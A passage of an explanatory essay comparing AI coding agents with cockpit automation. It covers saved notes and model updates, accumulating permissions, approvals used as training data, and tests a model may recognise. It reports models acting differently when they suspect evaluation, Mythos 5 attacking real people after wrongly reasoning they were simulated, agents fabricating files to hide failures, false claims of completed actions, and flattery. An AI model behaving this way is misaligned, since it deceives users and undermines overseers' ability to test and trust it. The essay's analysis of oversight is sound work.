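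An approval given to an AI agent is ambiguous in the same way. A user may approve the deletion of twelve branches after checking who owns them, or without checking because they have a meeting in two minutes. An agent that saves the approval as a preference has to guess which circumstances mattered. Unlike the Nest, it can ask whether the approval was a one-off, although this gives the user another question to answer.

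### Saved notes and new weights

People may say that an agent has learned something when it has only saved a note. Correcting a coding agent during a session does not normally change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. The agent may write the correction to a file, which the agent's program includes in the text the model receives in a later session. The weights change when a developer trains the model further or replaces it.

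| | Saved note | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text that the model receives | The model itself |
| Who makes the change | The agent or the user | Usually the developer |
| Who is affected | One user, project or team | Everyone who uses the new model |
| How a user can inspect it | By reading the file | Only by seeing how the model behaves |
| How a user can reverse it | By editing or deleting the note | By returning to the old model, if the developer still offers it |

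Suppose an agent begins proposing to delete more branches. The cause might be a note that "the user wants old branches removed", which the user can find and correct. But the agent might instead be running on a new model that is more likely to delete things, and then there is no note to correct. The user may not know which of the two has happened.

A readable note can still be unsafe. This one leaves out that the user had first checked who owned the branches, so a later session would have no record of that condition. A saved instruction never to delete shared branches also needs a deny rule to enforce it, because a note can't block an action.

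### Better models and worse teams

An update can make a model more accurate and still make the people who use it perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people worked with advice from a classifier for 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers replaced the classifier, which was right 80 per cent of the time, with one that was right 85 per cent of the time. Teams then did better than before if the new version made no new kinds of error, but worse if it did.

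Suppose the old version of a system gets 80 of 100 cases right. An experienced user has learned which 20 to check and corrects all of them, so the team gets everything right. The new version gets 85 right, but it makes mistakes in 10 of the 80 cases that the user has stopped checking. Until the user notices, those mistakes get through, and the team's accuracy falls from 100% to 90% even though the system's own accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%.

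One measure of compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which here is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues found that training a classifier on more data could give surprisingly low compatibility. Developers can penalise new errors more heavily during training, but this makes the new version somewhat less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted this penalty for individual users. In one set of tests, choosing the best version for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7 per cent on average, but the results varied widely and some personalised versions did worse than the general one.

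These early results come from classifiers that made the same type of decision repeatedly. A user may never see an agent handle enough similar cases to learn where it fails. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, performance settled again after the disruption, which is encouraging if updates are rare. But if a new model arrives every few months, along with changes to the program around it, some users may always be relearning where the agent fails.

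An update can also change who approves an action. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, it announced the change about a week beforehand. A user who missed the announcement could have kept expecting prompts that no longer appeared. This is close to an indirect mode change, except that it came from a company's decision rather than the agent's own logic.

### Learning on the job

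Airline pilots qualify on an aircraft before they carry passengers in it. By contrast, Anthropic studied coding sessions from about 235,000 people partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work.

New users may also misunderstand what a tool can do. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. In 450 of them, the user wrote as though the assistant had an ability it lacked, such as opening web pages, running code or remembering earlier conversations. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these cases and sometimes answered as though it had done what the user asked.

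That is about 4 per cent of conversations. Some of those users may have been testing the assistant's limits, while other misunderstandings would not appear in a log. Current agents can do many of the things that assistant could not, but this may make their limits harder to guess. Claude Code, for instance, keeps notes but not conversations from one session to the next, so users could wrongly assume that it remembers everything or nothing.

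People do adapt with time. Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, followed eight master's students for seven months as they used chatbots in internships, consulting and research. The students gradually adjusted their habits and expectations to what the tools could do. Pilots also learn from experience, but these students had to rely mostly on it, and the products kept changing. Eight students at a selective French university are a narrow sample, and a chatbot's mistake usually does less direct damage than an agent's.

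### How authority accumulates

An agent's authority can grow from one week to the next without anyone deciding to expand it. This differs from an autopilot, which gains no authority over the next flight when a crew approves one descent.

Suppose that on Monday a user creates a rule allowing an agent to run a project's tests. On Wednesday the user approves the deletion of some finished branches, and the agent saves a note that the user likes old branches cleared away. The following week, a colleague adds a step to the tests that resets a shared database. The rule may now cover the reset, because the command that starts the tests is the same. The note makes the agent more likely to propose deleting branches that nobody has discussed. The user made two reasonable decisions, and the agent can now do things the user didn't consider when making them.

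The program applies a saved permission as written, even if circumstances have changed. It doesn't enforce a remembered preference, but the preference influences what the agent proposes and how it interprets a vague request. The agent, or the check that reviews it, can also mistake an old approval for consent to something similar. Anthropic tries to prevent this in auto mode's classifier. A person can make the same mistake, for instance by approving a command because it resembles one that caused no trouble last week.

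Permissions can also combine in ways the user never considered. One may let the agent read customer records for a report, and another may let it upload files to a website for a different job. Together they could let it upload the records to the website. With *n* permissions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 permissions make 190 pairs. Most will be harmless, but the user is unlikely to have checked them all.

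Anthropic sees the growing use of automatic approval as a sign that users' trust is building steadily, though it adds that some users may just be configuring the product to their preferences. It also suggests that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. That may be true of the models' technical ability, but even a very capable agent needs to know whether the user meant an old permission to cover today's work.

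Saved settings can also undo a limit. In one episode that Yan reconstructed, a Codex user had set a filter to hide certain environment variables from the agent. Such variables often contain passwords. The filter removed them, but the program then loaded a saved snapshot of the command shell, which put them back. A controlled comparison reproduced the fault. Nobody reported a leak outside the user's machine.

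Five of Yan's 30 episodes went wrong when users resumed or restored earlier work. In a group of related reports, Codex displayed an old point in the conversation as the latest one, although the later work was still on the disk. Codex had stored a usage figure as a decimal, 82.0, which its code for resuming a task could not read. Users risked repeating finished work. Codex's developers merged a fix in September 2026, but it did not repair histories that were already stuck.

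Yan recommends that a program show what it will repeat before it offers to continue. Yan also recommends separating the restoration of a conversation from the restoration of files or outside systems, because returning a conversation to its state on Tuesday does not bring back a branch that the agent deleted on Wednesday.

### When approvals become training data

A user's approvals may outlast the session in another way if the developer uses them to train or evaluate later models. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi describe a potential feedback loop in which tired people approve actions with less scrutiny, the developer counts those approvals as successes, and training then favours whatever is easiest to approve. The agent could then learn to write more confident summaries and simpler plans, which people would scrutinise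 even less.

The evidence is much stronger for some links than for others.

| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People check less as approvals mount up | Fairly good. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session |
| Developers treat approval as success | Partial. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, but Mitchell and colleagues give no example of training on answers to permission prompts |
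| Training on approval favours output that is easy to approve | Indirect. It comes mainly from chatbots that flatter their users |
| Such output makes people check less | Limited. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of 12 people, a clearer display raised confidence in wrong answers |
| The effect grows from one model to the next | Conjecture |

If a developer used such clicks as training data, 83 of every 100 dangerous commands would be labeled "approved" at the testers' early detection rate, and 95 at the later rate. A model trained on those labels would learn very little about which commands to avoid.

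An episode with ChatGPT gives some support to the middle of the loop. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and that it thought this had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. The users were rating conversations, not approving actions, and nothing suggests that they were tired. The episode also shows that a developer can notice such an effect and reverse it.

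Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent might learn which failures its users are unlikely to notice. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not obtain. This research shows that agents can hide failures, but not that they learned to do so because reviewers were inattentive.

Developers can weaken the loop by training on something other than approval, such as whether the agent's code works or whether a separate check finds a violation. Mitchell and colleagues worry that the growing use of AI feedback reduces people's ability to correct models. But AI feedback would also reduce the influence of approvals from tired users, so its overall effect depends on how good that feedback is. To test one uncertain link in the loop directly, Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier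 to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

### Tests that a model may recognise

An aircraft flies the same way whether or not an inspector is on board, but a language model can look for signs that it is being tested, and many do. In a pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

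A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's own audit looked for an effect on the model's choices and found that in 43 per cent of the transcripts, readings of Mythos 5.2's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, this figure does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

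*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment suggesting that a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs on a task designed to tempt it into doing so. That fell to 7 per cent when the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The researcher calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial task, but it shows how much two successive versions of a model can differ in their behaviour and in their response to being told about a test.

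OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a correct description had the opposite effect to an incorrect one. The line given to Fable 5.2 also hinted at the test's purpose, which may be why it had an effect, though the models and tasks also differed.

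An agent that suspects it is being tested can also affect people outside the test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

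A test result for an agent is therefore weaker evidence about later behaviour than a certification flight is, and the agent can turn out better or worse than its test suggests. This would also affect the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, which rely on trial tasks. Certification has failed in aviation too, since Boeing's assessment of MCAS assumed faster and simpler responses than the pilots gave. With an agent, the machine as well as the people may behave differently from what the assessment assumed. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, which is more informative than a test score alone.

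### What an agent can do that an autopilot cannot

Learning can also prevent surprises. An agent that remembers that colleagues share a server can ask before doing anything on it, while an agent with no memory of earlier sessions may repeat last week's mistake. Users would not want to explain every project rule again each morning, and some would leave out a rule.

Human crew members also learn, and people don't generally consider a first officer more dangerous for having gained experience. Airlines use standard procedures and call-outs so that even pilots who have never flown together can expect certain actions from each other. An agent could likewise learn its user's preferences while following fixed rules about what it must always report or ask.

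An agent can also answer questions, which is an advantage over an autopilot. The crew who had left the wrong cruise altitude in the computer had to work out for themselves why the aircraft did not descend. A user can ask an agent why it stopped, what it plans to do next, or which notes it is relying on. But the answer may be wrong. Mythos 5's statements about harming real people did not match its actions, and O'Brien and colleagues found assistants that claimed to have done things they could not do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. For a question about permissions or saved notes, the settings and files are better evidence than the agent's description of them.

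Some people expect users to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act, often in the middle of a plan that the person has to keep track of. The students in Alcaras and Ricci's study were adapting to their tools, which gives some reason for optimism, but those tools mostly returned text.

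### The cockpit lessons that carry over

The findings about people transfer best to AI agents. Pilots overlooked changes they did not expect and approved instructions whose side effects they had not noticed, and users of agents have done both. Supervisors still have limited attention when the machine can learn, and weak feedback is still a problem.

Some of the remedies carry over too. Simpler modes would help with an agent's permission system, because that part follows fixed rules. Bainbridge's advice to keep practising the work by hand applies to a programmer who has to judge an agent's code, whichever model wrote it.

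Training needs the most revision. Pilots can rehearse a failure in a simulator because the aircraft will behave much the same next year. Users who are drilled on one model's faults may have false expectations of its successor. They would do better to practise skills that will still be useful after an update, such as checking which rules are active, restoring deleted work and stopping a task from another device.

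Mode awareness also has to extend beyond the current session. When a user returns to a project, the agent's program could show that the model is new, that an allow rule dates from a different task, or that the agent has changed a note since the user's last visit. It should do this only when something relevant has changed, because people would soon stop reading a notice that appeared every morning.
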